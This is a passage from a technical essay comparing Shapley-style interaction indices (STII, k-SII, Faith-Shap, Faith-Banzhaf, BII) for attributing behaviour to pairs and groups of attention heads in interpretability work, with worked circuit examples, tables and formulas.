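| Negation | "won't be disappointed" | 0.778 |
| Emphasis from opening the review | "A crisp psychological drama" | 0.48 |
| Emphasis from another word | "both inspiring" | 0.1 |
| Interaction opposite in sign to the words' own effects | a sentence praising three singers | −0.224 |
| Praise reported in the third person | "terrific effort" | −0.545 |

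The second model was a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, which predicted Boston house prices from 13 features. The researchers trained it on 385 houses, tested it on 121, and ablated a feature by replacing it with its average. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes, with interactions opposite in sign to the features' separate effects. The researchers think this is because the features are correlated. The third model was QANet, which does reading comprehension. There, the index matched "percentage" in a question with "percent" in the passage.

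These results are plausible but weak evidence for STII in particular, because the sentences are selected examples and the paper doesn't run SII or any other index on the same models. The exact formula requires evaluating every coalition, so for the two language tasks the researchers first chose a small set of influential words with Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. The scores therefore sum to the joint effect of the chosen words, and the selection could miss words that matter only in combination.

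### Dependence on the ablated baseline

Tsai and colleagues object that STII "impoverishes" the lower orders. When the explanation also includes pairs, a single component's score depends only on the empty context. The rest of the total effect is then assigned to the groups of size ℓ, which can distort their scores as well. The next section covers the 11-player game that Tsai and colleagues use to illustrate this and the alternative they propose.

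The objection applies especially to circuits, because components deep in a network often do nothing without earlier ones. If 26 heads work in series and ℓ = 2, every head scores 0 and every pair scores 1/325. If the analyst raises ℓ to 3, every pair also scores 0 and each triple scores 1/2,600. In the three-head circuit, the same change takes the score of the pair A and B from −2 to 0, so the index attributes their apparent redundancy to the triple instead. A claim about a pair based on STII should therefore state the maximum order.

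One reply is that the empty context is the right one when an analyst starts from a fully ablated baseline and asks what each head can do alone, then what each pair adds, and so on. For this purpose, a score of 0 for head A is correct, and averaging in contexts where C is intact would hide that A cannot do anything by itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's argument about absence supports this reply, although they warn that such methods may suit a model poorly if no baseline represents absence.

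The reply covers only the lower orders, since top-order scores average over many contexts, and it doesn't help an analyst who wants to explain the working model. That analyst can instead apply STII to the damage from ablating a set K, v(N) − v(N \ K), which has the same total. Each component's individual score is then the loss from ablating it alone. In the three-head circuit, these scores are 0 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C. The pair A and B scores +4, and each of them with C scores −2. The signs of pair scores are reversed, so positive scores now mean redundancy. Apart from sign, the pair scores are those of the chaining index, which gives as much weight to nearly intact contexts as STII gives to nearly ablated ones.

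### n-Shapley values

Another route to efficiency keeps the SII scores of the largest groups and adjusts the smaller ones to fit. For pairs, the score of a single component is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pairwise SII scores:

$$I(\{i\}) = \phi_i - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} I_{\text{SII}}(\{i,j\})$$

Each pair's score enters the total once and leaves it again in two halves, so the sum remains v(N) − v(∅). Lundberg and colleagues had already used this version for pairs when Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended it to any order under the name n-Shapley values. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) uses the name n-SII, and k-SII is also common. With maximum order ℓ,

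$$I_{k\text{-SII}}(S) = \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |K| \le \ell - |S|}} B_{|K|}\, I_{\text{SII}}(S \cup K)$$

The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. They are the coefficients that keep the total constant as ℓ rises. For example, adding a triple with an SII of 1 subtracts 1/2 from each of its three pairs and adds 1/6 to each of its three members, so the total changes by 1 − 3/2 + 3/6 = 0.

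| Group | ℓ = 1, both indices | ℓ = 2, STII | ℓ = 2, k-SII | ℓ = 3, both indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| A, C | | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B, C | | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| A, B, C | | | | −6 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

STII and k-SII both equal the Shapley values when ℓ = 1 and the Möbius coefficients when ℓ = n. For values of ℓ in between, splitting each group's score equally among its members gives the Shapley values under either index. For C with ℓ = 2, this gives 0 + 4/2 + 4/2 = 4 under STII and 1 + 3/2 + 3/2 = 4 under k-SII. Equal splitting gives the Shapley values for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, because each of the r members in a unanimity game must then receive 1/r.

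The two-additive formula in the previous section uses the k-SII scores with ℓ = 2, so these scores have the same errors on partly ablated circuits.

The weakness of k-SII is its scores for single features. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model in which each of three features adds 1 to the output and all three together add another c. Under STII, each feature scores 1 and each pair c/3. Under k-SII, each pair scores c/2 and each feature 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6, even though every feature raises the output in every context. (The paper gives 1 − c/3, but this doesn't follow from its own definition.) In a chain of 26 heads, k-SII would give every head a score of −0.46, and the pairs would sum to 13. The scores add up to 1, but −46% is not a sensible measure of how much of the behaviour a necessary head accounts for.

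Such disagreements arise only from interactions above the maximum order ℓ. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has no such interactions, k-SII, STII and Faith-Shap all equal the Möbius coefficients. An analyst can therefore test an explanation by raising ℓ and checking whether the existing scores change.

Bordt and von Luxburg calculated interactions of all orders for several classifiers on small data sets, and found that random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers relied on interactions among many features. Measuring these interactions requires precise values of v. They tested this with checkerboard functions of ten variables, in which the only true interaction involved either three or seven variables. With too few samples, false interactions appeared at lower orders. When the true interaction involved three variables, the false ones disappeared as the sample grew. When it involved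 seven, Bordt and von Luxburg could detect it reliably but not estimate it precisely with a reasonable number of samples.

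## Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf: interactions as the best-fitting polynomial

Efficiency constrains an explanation at only one point, because the scores need only add up correctly for the intact circuit. They can still be wrong for every partly ablated state. Tsai and colleagues therefore ask for scores that approximate v(S) on all coalitions at once. The prediction for a coalition S is the sum of the scores of all groups inside it:

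$$\hat v(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S,\ |R| \le \ell} I(R)$$

This is a polynomial of degree ℓ in n variables, where each variable is 1 if its component is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The constant term is the score of the empty group. An index is faithful in this sense if its scores minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\,\bigl(v(S) - \hat v(S)\bigr)^2$$

for some weighting μ of the coalitions. Every weight must be positive, and only the empty and full coalitions may have infinite weight.

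For 26 heads and ℓ = 2, the polynomial has 352 coefficients to match about 67 million values, so some error usually remains. If v has no interactions above order ℓ, the fit is exact, as *TT-FSI* (2026) notes for Faith-Shap.

Faith-Banzhaf gives all coalitions equal weight. Faith-Shap requires the polynomial to be exact for the empty and full coalitions, and weights the others by size. In the three-head circuit, A and B can each copy the name that C selects. With ℓ = 2, both indices give the pair A and B a score of −3 and each pair with C a score of +3. Faith-Shap gives each single head 1. Faith-Banzhaf gives each single head 1.5 and the empty coalition −0.75.

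| Heads left intact | v(S) | Faith-Shap prediction | Faith-Banzhaf prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| A, B or C alone | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
| C with A or B | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 6 | 6.75 |

Faith-Shap is exact for the empty set and the full set of components and off by 1 for every other subset, while Faith-Banzhaf is off by 0.75 for every subset. With three components, the Faith-Shap scores are the same as the k-SII scores from the previous section, but the two indices can differ when there are four or more.

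### Another meaning of "faithful"

Circuit researchers use the same word for something else. A circuit C is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures this with a ratio, which in the notation of games is

$$\frac{v(C) - v(\emptyset)}{v(N) - v(\emptyset)}$$

where N contains all the model's components and a perfect circuit scores 1. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, computes this ratio for circuits of many sizes. It then reports both the area under the resulting curve and the area between the curve and 1.

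Circuit faithfulness evaluates a set of components using the network's output for that one coalition, whereas the faithfulness of an index depends on how well its list of scores predicts the outputs for all coalitions. Heads A and C alone reach the full value of 6, so as a circuit they have a faithfulness of 1, although the Faith-Shap polynomial predicts only 5 for them.

Neither property shows how much the intact model depends on the components. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) makes this point about circuits, because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed. It adds a second measure, the effect of patching the circuit itself.

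### Least squares and the Banzhaf index

The regression approach is older than its use in machine learning. Hammer and Holzman studied the equal-weight problem in 1992 in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*. They mention that work on electrical switching circuits in the 1960s had already led to an essentially equivalent result for linear fits.

Their result follows from a property of any least-squares fit. At the minimum, no small change to a coefficient can reduce the total squared error. Changing the score of a component i shifts the prediction by the same amount for every coalition that contains i, so the errors on those coalitions must average to zero. Changing the constant term shifts every prediction equally, so the errors over all coalitions must average to zero, and therefore so must the errors over the coalitions without i.

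The average gain from restoring i is therefore the same in the polynomial as in the network. In a linear polynomial this gain is always the coefficient of i, so the coefficient is the Banzhaf value.

The same reasoning works for pairs. The errors of the best-fitting polynomial of degree 2 average to zero within each of four groups of coalitions, those with both i and j, only i, only j, and neither. The polynomial and the network therefore have the same average discrete derivative for the pair. The polynomial's derivative is the same in every context and equals the pair's coefficient, so this coefficient equals the network's average derivative, which is the Banzhaf interaction index (BII).

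Grabisch and colleagues solved the problem for every degree. The best polynomial of degree ℓ is the only one that has the same BII as v for every group of up to ℓ components. For groups of exactly ℓ components, the coefficient is the BII itself. Smaller groups need a correction, which for single components with ℓ = 2 is

$$I(\{i\}) = \beta_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} I_{\text{BII}}(\{i,j\})$$

Head C has a Banzhaf value of 4.5 and a BII of 3 with each of the other heads, so its score is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5.

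BII can also be obtained from a simpler regression. Marichal and Mathonet (2014), in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, fit v using only the components in the group S, and the leading coefficient is again the BII of S. For A and B, this means averaging v over the two states of C. The average is 0 with neither head, 3 with only A, 3 with only B and 3 with both, so the BII is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. The BII of a pair is therefore the interaction term of an ordinary two-by-two experiment in which the rest of the network varies at random.

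Marichal and Mathonet earlier derived their weighted Banzhaf index as the leading coefficient of a degree-ℓ polynomial fit that weights each coalition by its probability. They also showed how to calculate R², the share of the variation in v across coalitions that the polynomial explains. In the three-head circuit with equal weights, R² is 73% for the linear fit and 93% for the quadratic one.

Hammer and Holzman also considered linear fits that must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, which they called "faithful". With equal weights on the other coalitions, each coefficient is the Banzhaf value plus a common adjustment. The Banzhaf values of A, B and C sum to 7.5, which is 1.5 more than an exact fit allows, so each falls by 0.5, to 1, 1 and 4. These are the Shapley values, but in larger circuits getting them requires unequal weights, which Charnes and colleagues found in 1988.

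### What the axioms determine

Tsai and colleagues ask which weightings produce scores that satisfy the usual axioms. Every faithful index is linear in v. Such an index is symmetric if and only if a coalition's weight depends only on its size.

The dummy axiom is more restrictive. A component with no effect can still receive a score if its presence carries information about how many other components are intact, because the regression can use it as a proxy for them. Tsai and colleagues prove that when all weights are finite, the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms leave only two free parameters: a, the share of the total weight on coalitions that contain a given component, and b, the share on coalitions that contain a given pair.

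If b = a², the weighting corresponds to keeping each component independently with probability a. If b is larger, it corresponds to drawing a single probability from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and then keeping each component independently with that probability. Without the regression requirement, the same three axioms left 25 constants free for a pair of heads in a 26-head circuit.

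One further axiom determines both parameters. With generalised 2-efficiency, which preserves the summed scores of two components when they merge, a is 1/2 and b is 1/4. All coalitions then have equal weight, and the result is Faith-Banzhaf:

$$I_{\text{FB}}(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{\ell-|S|} \sum_{\substack{R \supset S \\ |R| > \ell}} \left(\tfrac12\right)^{|R|-|S|} \binom{|R|-|S|-1}{\ell-|S|}\, m(R)$$

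Efficiency instead requires infinite weight on the empty and full coalitions. With a finite weight, the regression could accept some error on the intact network in exchange for smaller errors elsewhere. An infinite weight rules this out and turns the two terms into constraints: the constant must equal v(∅), and all the scores together must add up to v(N). Tsai and colleagues prove that only one faithful index satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. This is Faith-Shap, with the weights

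$$\mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \quad \text{for } 1 \le |S| \le n-1, \qquad \mu(\emptyset) = \mu(N) = \infty$$

and the scores, for non-empty groups,

$$I_{\text{FS}}(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{\ell-|S|}\,\frac{|S|}{\ell+|S|}\binom{\ell}{|S|} \sum_{\substack{R \supset S \\ |R| > \ell}} \frac{\binom{|R|-1}{\ell}}{\binom{|R|+\ell-1}{\ell+|S|}}\, m(R)$$

With ℓ = 1, these are the Shapley values. In both formulas, the score of a group S is its own Möbius coefficient plus a multiple of the coefficient of each group that contains S and has more than ℓ members. The sign of the multiplier alternates with the size of S, so in the three-head circuit the triple's −6 lowers the pair scores but raises the scores of single heads.

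Faith-Shap gives much more weight than Faith-Banzhaf to very small and very large coalitions. In a circuit of 26 heads, coalitions with exactly one head intact or exactly one ablated receive 27% of Faith-Shap's finite weight, compared with less than 0.0001% under Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all coalitions equally. Coalitions with 13 heads intact receive 2% under Faith-Shap and 15% under Faith-Banzhaf.

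For groups of size ℓ, the Faith-Shap score is also a weighted average of discrete derivatives. In terms of the average derivative D_S(p), where every other component stays intact with probability p,

$$I_{\text{FS}}(S) = \frac{(2\ell-1)!}{((\ell-1)!)^2}\int_0^1 p^{\ell-1}(1-p)^{\ell-1}\,D_S(p)\,dp \qquad \text{for } |S| = \ell$$

For pairs, the weight is 6p(1 − p), highest at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Although the regression puts infinite weight on the intact network, the context in which all 24 other heads are intact gets only 0.9% of the weight in a pair's score, compared with 4% under the Shapley interaction index (SII) and 0.3% under the Shapley-Taylor index (STII). As ℓ rises, the weight concentrates around p = 1/2, so the top-order scores depend more and more on half-ablated networks, as BII scores do.

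### The 11-player example

Tsai and colleagues illustrate their case with a task for a team drawn from 11 people. The task needs at least two people. Each person contributes 1, but every pair on the team loses p because the two may not cooperate:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |S| \le 1 \\ |S| - p\,\binom{|S|}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They argue that a good explanation should give each person a score of about 1 and each pair about −p. With ℓ = 2, the indices give the following scores:

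| Index | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |
| STII | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| BII | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |

For p = 0.1, the same pair is redundant under Faith-Shap, synergistic under STII and neither under SII. For p = 0.2, STII gives every person and pair a score of 0, because the full team's payoff, v(N), is 0 and so is the payoff of each person alone. Yet every team of 2 to 10 people has a positive payoff, which peaks at 3 for teams of 5 or 6.

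The discrete derivatives explain the disagreement. A pair's derivative is 2 − p when nobody else is present, because neither person can do the task alone. It is −1 − p with one other person and −p with two or more. Any weighted average of these values equals −p, plus twice the weight on the empty context, minus the weight on contexts with one other person.

| Index | Weight with no others | Weight with one other | Pair score relative to −p |
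|---|---|---|---|
| STII | 18.2% | 16.4% | +0.20 |
| SII | 10.0% | 10.0% | +0.10 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | +0.01 |
| BII and Faith-Banzhaf | 0.2% | 1.8% | −0.01 |
| Chaining index | 1.8% | 3.6% | 0 |

STII's positive score reflects real synergy between two people who start with nobody else, a situation that STII weights much more heavily than the other indices do.

Tsai and colleagues designed this game to show the strengths of their index, and it suits a quadratic fit because, apart from the 11 one-person teams, v is exactly a polynomial of degree 2, with coefficients 1 and −p. They also call these scores intuitive, so in judging what makes a good explanation, they already assume that the scores should be regression coefficients. If −p is the right answer for a pair, the chaining index and the external index, which measures the derivative with everyone else present, both give it exactly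 without a regression.

The second example, about a family that builds wind turbines, has the same design. The payoff follows a smooth curve except for one-person teams. The pair scores are +0.07 for Faith-Shap, −0.12 for SII and −0.29 for STII.

For predicting payoffs, k-SII, the efficient version of SII, is a fairer comparison than SII itself. When p = 0.2, k-SII gives each person 0.5 and each pair −0.1, so it predicts a payoff of 1.5 for a team of five. The true payoff is 3, and Faith-Shap predicts 2.86. So Faith-Shap predicts the payoffs of most teams much better than even k-SII does.

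The conclusion reverses if the exception applies to the ten-person teams instead. Suppose the one-person teams follow the formula, but v is 1 lower than the formula for the 11 teams missing exactly one person. With p = 0.1, the full team is worth 5.5, a team of ten is worth 4.5 and a team of nine is worth 5.4. In the full team, every pair then has a derivative of 5.5 − 4.5 − 4.5 + 5.4 = +1.9. Faith-Shap gives one-person and ten-person teams the same weight, so its scores remain 0.95 and −0.091, and the pair score has the wrong sign for someone analysing the intact network.

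### How much the uniqueness theorem proves

STII and k-SII also satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index that satisfies these axioms and solves a regression problem of the form they define. The regression requirement makes Faith-Shap unique among indices that satisfy the four axioms, as the interaction distribution axiom does for STII.

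They consider this requirement more natural because the Shapley value already meets it with ℓ = 1. This is a good argument if readers will use the scores to predict what happens under various ablations. It is weaker if the claim is about one pair in one state of the network, because the analyst then doesn't need to approximate the other states. Using squared error is also a choice, as is requiring one set of scores to fit all coalitions at once.

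Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, proved that the SII scores of pairs also solve a weighted least-squares problem, though a different one from Faith-Shap's. For larger groups, they had empirical support but no proof. Their approximation adds pair scores to the existing Shapley-value approximation, whereas Faith-Shap fits all orders together. They object that Faith-Shap scores, unlike SII scores, change with the maximum order, which makes explanations of different orders hard to compare.

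### Scores for single components

Tsai and colleagues also tested their index on BERT, a language model, by classifying short film reviews as positive or negative, with the words of each review as the players. The strongest interaction in one review was between "Never" and "forgot" (+0.818), each of which lowered the predicted probability of a positive review on its own. "Headache" and "instead" had a positive interaction (+0.396) for a different reason. Both words were negative, but together they lowered that probability by less than the sum of their separate effects.

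Faith-Shap, STII and SII found similar word pairs in this experiment. The researchers thought Faith-Shap's advantage was in its scores for single words, because STII measures each word in an otherwise empty text and SII leaves the Shapley values unadjusted.

When an explanation includes pairs, a component's Faith-Shap score may not equal its effect in any ablation or any average of those effects. Suppose 26 heads work in series and produce an effect of 1 only if all are intact. With interactions up to pairs (ℓ = 2), each pair scores 1/117 and each head scores −8/117, or about −0.07. The scores for all heads and pairs add up to 1. Restoring a head never lowers the output, so no average of its effects could be negative. The negative scores only offset the pair terms, which would otherwise make the polynomial predict too large an output for half-ablated networks.

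Single scores also depend on which interactions the analyst includes. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends Faith-Shap to any chosen set of interactions, so an analyst could include only the pairs that seem plausible. In the three-head circuit, A scores 1 if the explanation has no pairs, −0.5 if A and C is the only pair, and 1 if it has all three pairs. The choice changes how credit is divided between a component and its interactions, but the paper proves that splitting each interaction's score equally among its members always recovers the Shapley values. When A and C is the only pair, the pair scores 3, so A's total is −0.5 + 3/2 = 1.

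Single scores also depend on whether the polynomial starts from the fully ablated network or the intact one. An analyst can write the same Faith-Shap polynomial in terms of which components are ablated, so that it predicts damage instead of behaviour. Every prediction stays the same, but each component's single score becomes its old score plus the scores of all its pairs. In the 11-player game with p = 0.1, a person's score falls from 0.95 to 0.05. The new score is close to the true loss when one person leaves the full team, which is 0, while the old score is far from what one person achieves alone, which is also 0. The ablation form therefore suits an analyst who wants single scores to approximate single ablations of the intact network.

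### Fit near the intact network

Faith-Banzhaf may not predict the intact network's behaviour correctly, because the intact network is only one of the 2ⁿ coalitions it fits. In the 11-player game with p = 0.1, its polynomial gives the full team a value of 5.35 instead of 5.5. For 26 heads in series, it predicts an output of 0.000005 for the intact network, where the true value is 1.

The mean squared error in that case is only about 0.000000015, since the output is 0 for every other coalition. The average error can therefore be small even when the polynomial completely fails to describe the behaviour. R² is a better guide here, because it shows that the polynomial explains only 0.0005% of the variation. In other cases, R² can be high even though the errors are concentrated near the intact network.

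Faith-Shap matches the intact network's output by construction, but it can be badly wrong when a single component is ablated. For the same 26 heads, its polynomial predicts that ablating any one head lowers the output from 1 to 0.85, but the true output is 0. A quadratic curve cannot stay near 0 for coalitions of up to 25 heads and then jump to 1 at 26, so the regression spreads the jump over many coalition sizes.

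One remedy is to give more weight to inputs near the intact network. Marichal and Mathonet's method lets an analyst keep each component with a probability of 0.9, which ablates an average of 2.6 of the 26 heads. In the three-head circuit, this gives A and B a score of −5.4 and A and C a score of +0.6, close to their derivatives of −6 and 0 in the intact circuit. The index satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy, but neither efficiency nor 2-efficiency. The axioms that make Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf unique therefore exclude the weightings that best suit claims about a working network.

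## How the indices differ on the same circuit

Most of the pair scores in the previous sections are averages of the same discrete derivatives over different contexts. One curve for each pair, derived from Owen's multilinear extension, therefore shows where the indices disagree and why.

### One curve for each pair

Suppose each component i stays intact with its own probability xᵢ, independently of the others. The multilinear extension g is the expected behaviour:

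$$g(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{R \subseteq N} m(R) \prod_{i \in R} x_i$$

Each product is the probability that every member of R is intact. No variable appears squared, so g changes along a straight line as any one xᵢ changes, and the slope of that line is the value of g at xᵢ = 1 minus its value at xᵢ = 0. Taking the slope in xᵢ and then in xⱼ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = g_{11} - g_{10} - g_{01} + g_{00} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta_{ij}v(T)\bigr]$$

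where the subscripts show whether i and j are intact (1) or ablated (0), and T is the random set of other components that stay intact. Setting all the other probabilities to the same value p gives the curve D(p) of earlier sections. It starts at the pair's Möbius coefficient (p = 0) and ends at the derivative that an analyst measures by noising the pair in an otherwise intact network (p = 1).

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that every cardinal-probabilistic index averages this curve over p, with one distribution for each group size. If the distribution has density f, a context with t of the other n − 2 components intact gets the weight

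$$\int_0^1 p^{t}(1-p)^{n-2-t} f(p)\,dp$$

With f = 1, the integral equals t!(n − 2 − t)!/(n − 1)!, which is the weight in the Shapley interaction index (SII). *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves the same identity for groups of any size. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes that the curve is a polynomial of degree at most n − 2, so its exact values at n − 1 different values of p determine the whole curve.

| Index | Density over p for a pair | Mean of p | Variance of p |
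|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | all at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STII, ℓ = 2 | 2(1 − p) | 1/3 | 1/18 |
| SII | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | 6p(1 − p) | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| BII, and Faith-Banzhaf with ℓ = 2 | all at 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chaining index | 2p | 2/3 | 1/18 |
| External index (noising) | all at 1 | 1 | 0 |

These indices can disagree on the sign of a pair's interaction only if the pair's curve crosses zero. In the 11-player game, with a penalty of 0.1 for each pair, the curve is (1 − p)⁸(2 − 11p) − 0.1, which is positive below about p = 0.15 and negative above it. The Shapley-Taylor index (STII) puts 28% of its weight on the positive range, SII 15%, Faith-Shap 6% and the Banzhaf interaction index (BII) none. The pair's scores fall in the same order, from +0.1 under STII to −0.113 under BII.

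### Three heads in series or in parallel

In a three-way AND gate, the output is 1 only if all three heads are intact. A pair then has a derivative of 1 if the third head is intact and 0 otherwise, so the curve is simply p. In a three-way OR gate, any one head is enough. The derivative is −1 if the third head is ablated and 0 otherwise, and the curve is −(1 − p). With ℓ = 2, the scores are:

| Index | AND, pair | AND, single head | OR, pair | OR, single head |
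|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/2 | 1/3 |
| BII | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| STII | 1/3 | 0 | −2/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | −1/2 | 5/6 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/2 | 3/4 |

The pair score for the AND gate is the mean of p, which is why four of the five indices tie. The SII, BII and Faith-Shap scores for each pair are also equal in any circuit where no interaction involves more than three components, because each pair's curve is then a straight line and its average depends only on the mean of p.

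The same rule explains the earlier scores in the three-head circuit, where A and B can each copy the name that C selects. The curve for A and B is −6p, so each index gives the pair −6 times its mean of p. The curve for A and C is 6(1 − p), so an index with a larger mean gives a lower score. Each score is a correct average for its own mix of contexts, so there is no need to choose one as the true interaction.

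The single scores differ much more. Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf give each head of the AND gate a negative score, although restoring a head never lowers the output. Restoring one head raises the output by 1 if both other heads are intact, and by 0 otherwise. A polynomial of degree 2 can't match this pattern, because the gain it predicts must change by the same amount, the pair score, with each additional intact head. The closest fit predicts a negative gain when no other head is intact, and this predicted gain is the single score.

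| Other heads intact | True gain | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5/6 | 3/4 |

The Faith-Shap column is the ordinary least-squares line through the three true gains. The Faith-Banzhaf column is fitted the same way but counts the middle row twice, because two contexts have exactly one other head intact. Both lines have the right average gain, which is the Shapley value of 1/3 for Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf value of 1/4 for Faith-Banzhaf. But to keep that average and still rise towards 1 when both other heads are intact, each line has to start below 0 when neither is.

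Different weights would not solve the problem. No quadratic passes through the true outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1 for zero, one, two and three intact heads. In the best fit, the errors at successive sizes alternate in sign, except for any that the analyst forces to zero at the two ends. The predicted output for one intact head is therefore always below the prediction for none, so every faithful index whose weights depend only on coalition size gives these heads negative single scores when ℓ = 2.

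In the OR gate, the gains are 1, 0 and 0, and the Faith-Shap line falls from 5/6 to −1/6. The single scores look sensible here because the false prediction of harm is now at the other end of the line, where both other heads are intact.

### Swapping intact and ablated

An analyst can also describe the same circuit by the damage from ablating a set K, which is v(N) − v(N \ K). For the AND gate, ablating any one head does all the damage, so the damage game is an OR gate; likewise, the damage game for an OR gate is an AND gate. Both descriptions use the same experiments and outputs.

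The swap reverses the sign of a pair's derivative and exchanges each context with its complement, so the new curve is −D(1 − p). If an index's density is symmetric about p = 1/2, the swap therefore changes only the sign of the pair's score. This holds for SII, for BII and, when ℓ = 2, for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. More generally, the swap preserves the magnitude of Faith-Shap scores for groups of size ℓ and reverses their sign only when ℓ is even.

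STII does not have this property. Its density is the mirror image of the chaining index's, as the Möbius coefficient's is of the external index's. STII's score for a pair therefore changes in size as well as in sign, from 1/3 in the AND gate to −2/3 in the OR gate. The OR score is larger in size because STII gives most weight to networks that are mostly ablated, where heads in parallel interact most strongly and heads in series do not interact.

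A majority vote among three heads shows the difference more clearly, because its damage game is also a majority vote. An index that only changes sign under the swap, such as SII, must give each pair 0, the only score equal to its own negative. STII gives each pair 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this more reasonable than SII's 0, because no single head can produce the output and a majority is "all about interaction".

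However, STII also gives each pair 1/3 in the damage game, where a positive score means redundancy. An analyst using STII would therefore call the same pair synergistic when starting from the ablated network and redundant when starting from the intact one. The majority vote has both properties, but neither is visible in the SII score of 0.

The swap changes the Faith-Shap scores of single heads, as explained in the previous section, but not their Shapley or Banzhaf values. For the AND gate, each head's Faith-Shap score rises from −1/6 to −1/6 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5/6, close to the true damage of 1 from ablating one head.

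### Four heads, and a higher maximum order

Adding a fourth head separates the indices that tied. In a four-way AND gate, a pair's derivative is 1 only if both other heads are intact, so the curve is p². Each index averages this curve using its own weights over p, which gives the squared mean of p plus its variance. SII, Faith-Shap and BII all have a mean of 1/2, but their variances are 1/12, 1/20 and 0, so their scores are 1/3, 3/10 and 1/4. The scores differ only because the indices spread their weight over p more or less widely.

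Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, derived another index of this kind from multi-criteria decision analysis. They approximated a Choquet integral by simpler ones, minimising the squared error over all possible scores of an option instead of only the extremes. For pairs, the density is 30p²(1 − p)², which is narrower than Faith-Shap's, and each pair in the four-way AND gate scores 2/7. For single components, the density is 6p(1 − p), which Faith-Shap uses for pairs.

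With longer chains, the choice of index matters far more. If 26 heads work in series and produce an effect of 1, a pair's curve is p²⁴:

| Index | Pair score, 26 heads in series |
|---|---|
| External | 1 |
| Chaining | 0.077 |
| SII | 0.040 |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | 0.0085 |
| STII, ℓ = 2 | 0.0031 |
| BII | 0.00000006 |
| Möbius coefficient | 0 |

A researcher who keeps only the pairs above a fixed threshold could find every pair in the chain with one index and none with another. BII in particular gives very little weight to contexts in which a long chain can work.

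Raising the maximum order from 2 to 3 leaves SII and BII unchanged but alters the other indices, sometimes drastically. These are the pair scores for four heads:

| Index | AND, ℓ = 2 | AND, ℓ = 3 | OR, ℓ = 2 | OR, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| BII | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| STII | 1/6 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| k-SII | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/3 | −5/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | −1/5 | −3/10 | −4/5 |
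| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −3/4 |

Under STII with ℓ = 3, each pair's score is its Möbius coefficient. Faith-Shap gives each triple in the AND gate a score of 1/2. With three heads intact, the triple's score alone would predict an output of 1/2, but the true output is 0. Adding the three pair scores of −1/5 and the three single scores of 1/20 lowers the prediction to 0.05. The negative pair scores are corrections, like the negative single scores at ℓ = 2.

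When ℓ = 3, Faith-Shap gives pairs of heads in series and in parallel the same sign, so a negative score does not show redundancy. This is probably the most important difference between the indices for anyone reading a published table. Only the scores of the largest groups, those of size ℓ, are averages of discrete derivatives. A researcher who wants to claim from Faith-Shap scores that two heads are synergistic or redundant should therefore set ℓ = 2, or report how the pair score changes as ℓ rises.

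The gaps between indices are also informative. A conversion formula that Fujimoto and colleagues give for cardinal-probabilistic indices expands each one around BII. For a pair, the expansions begin

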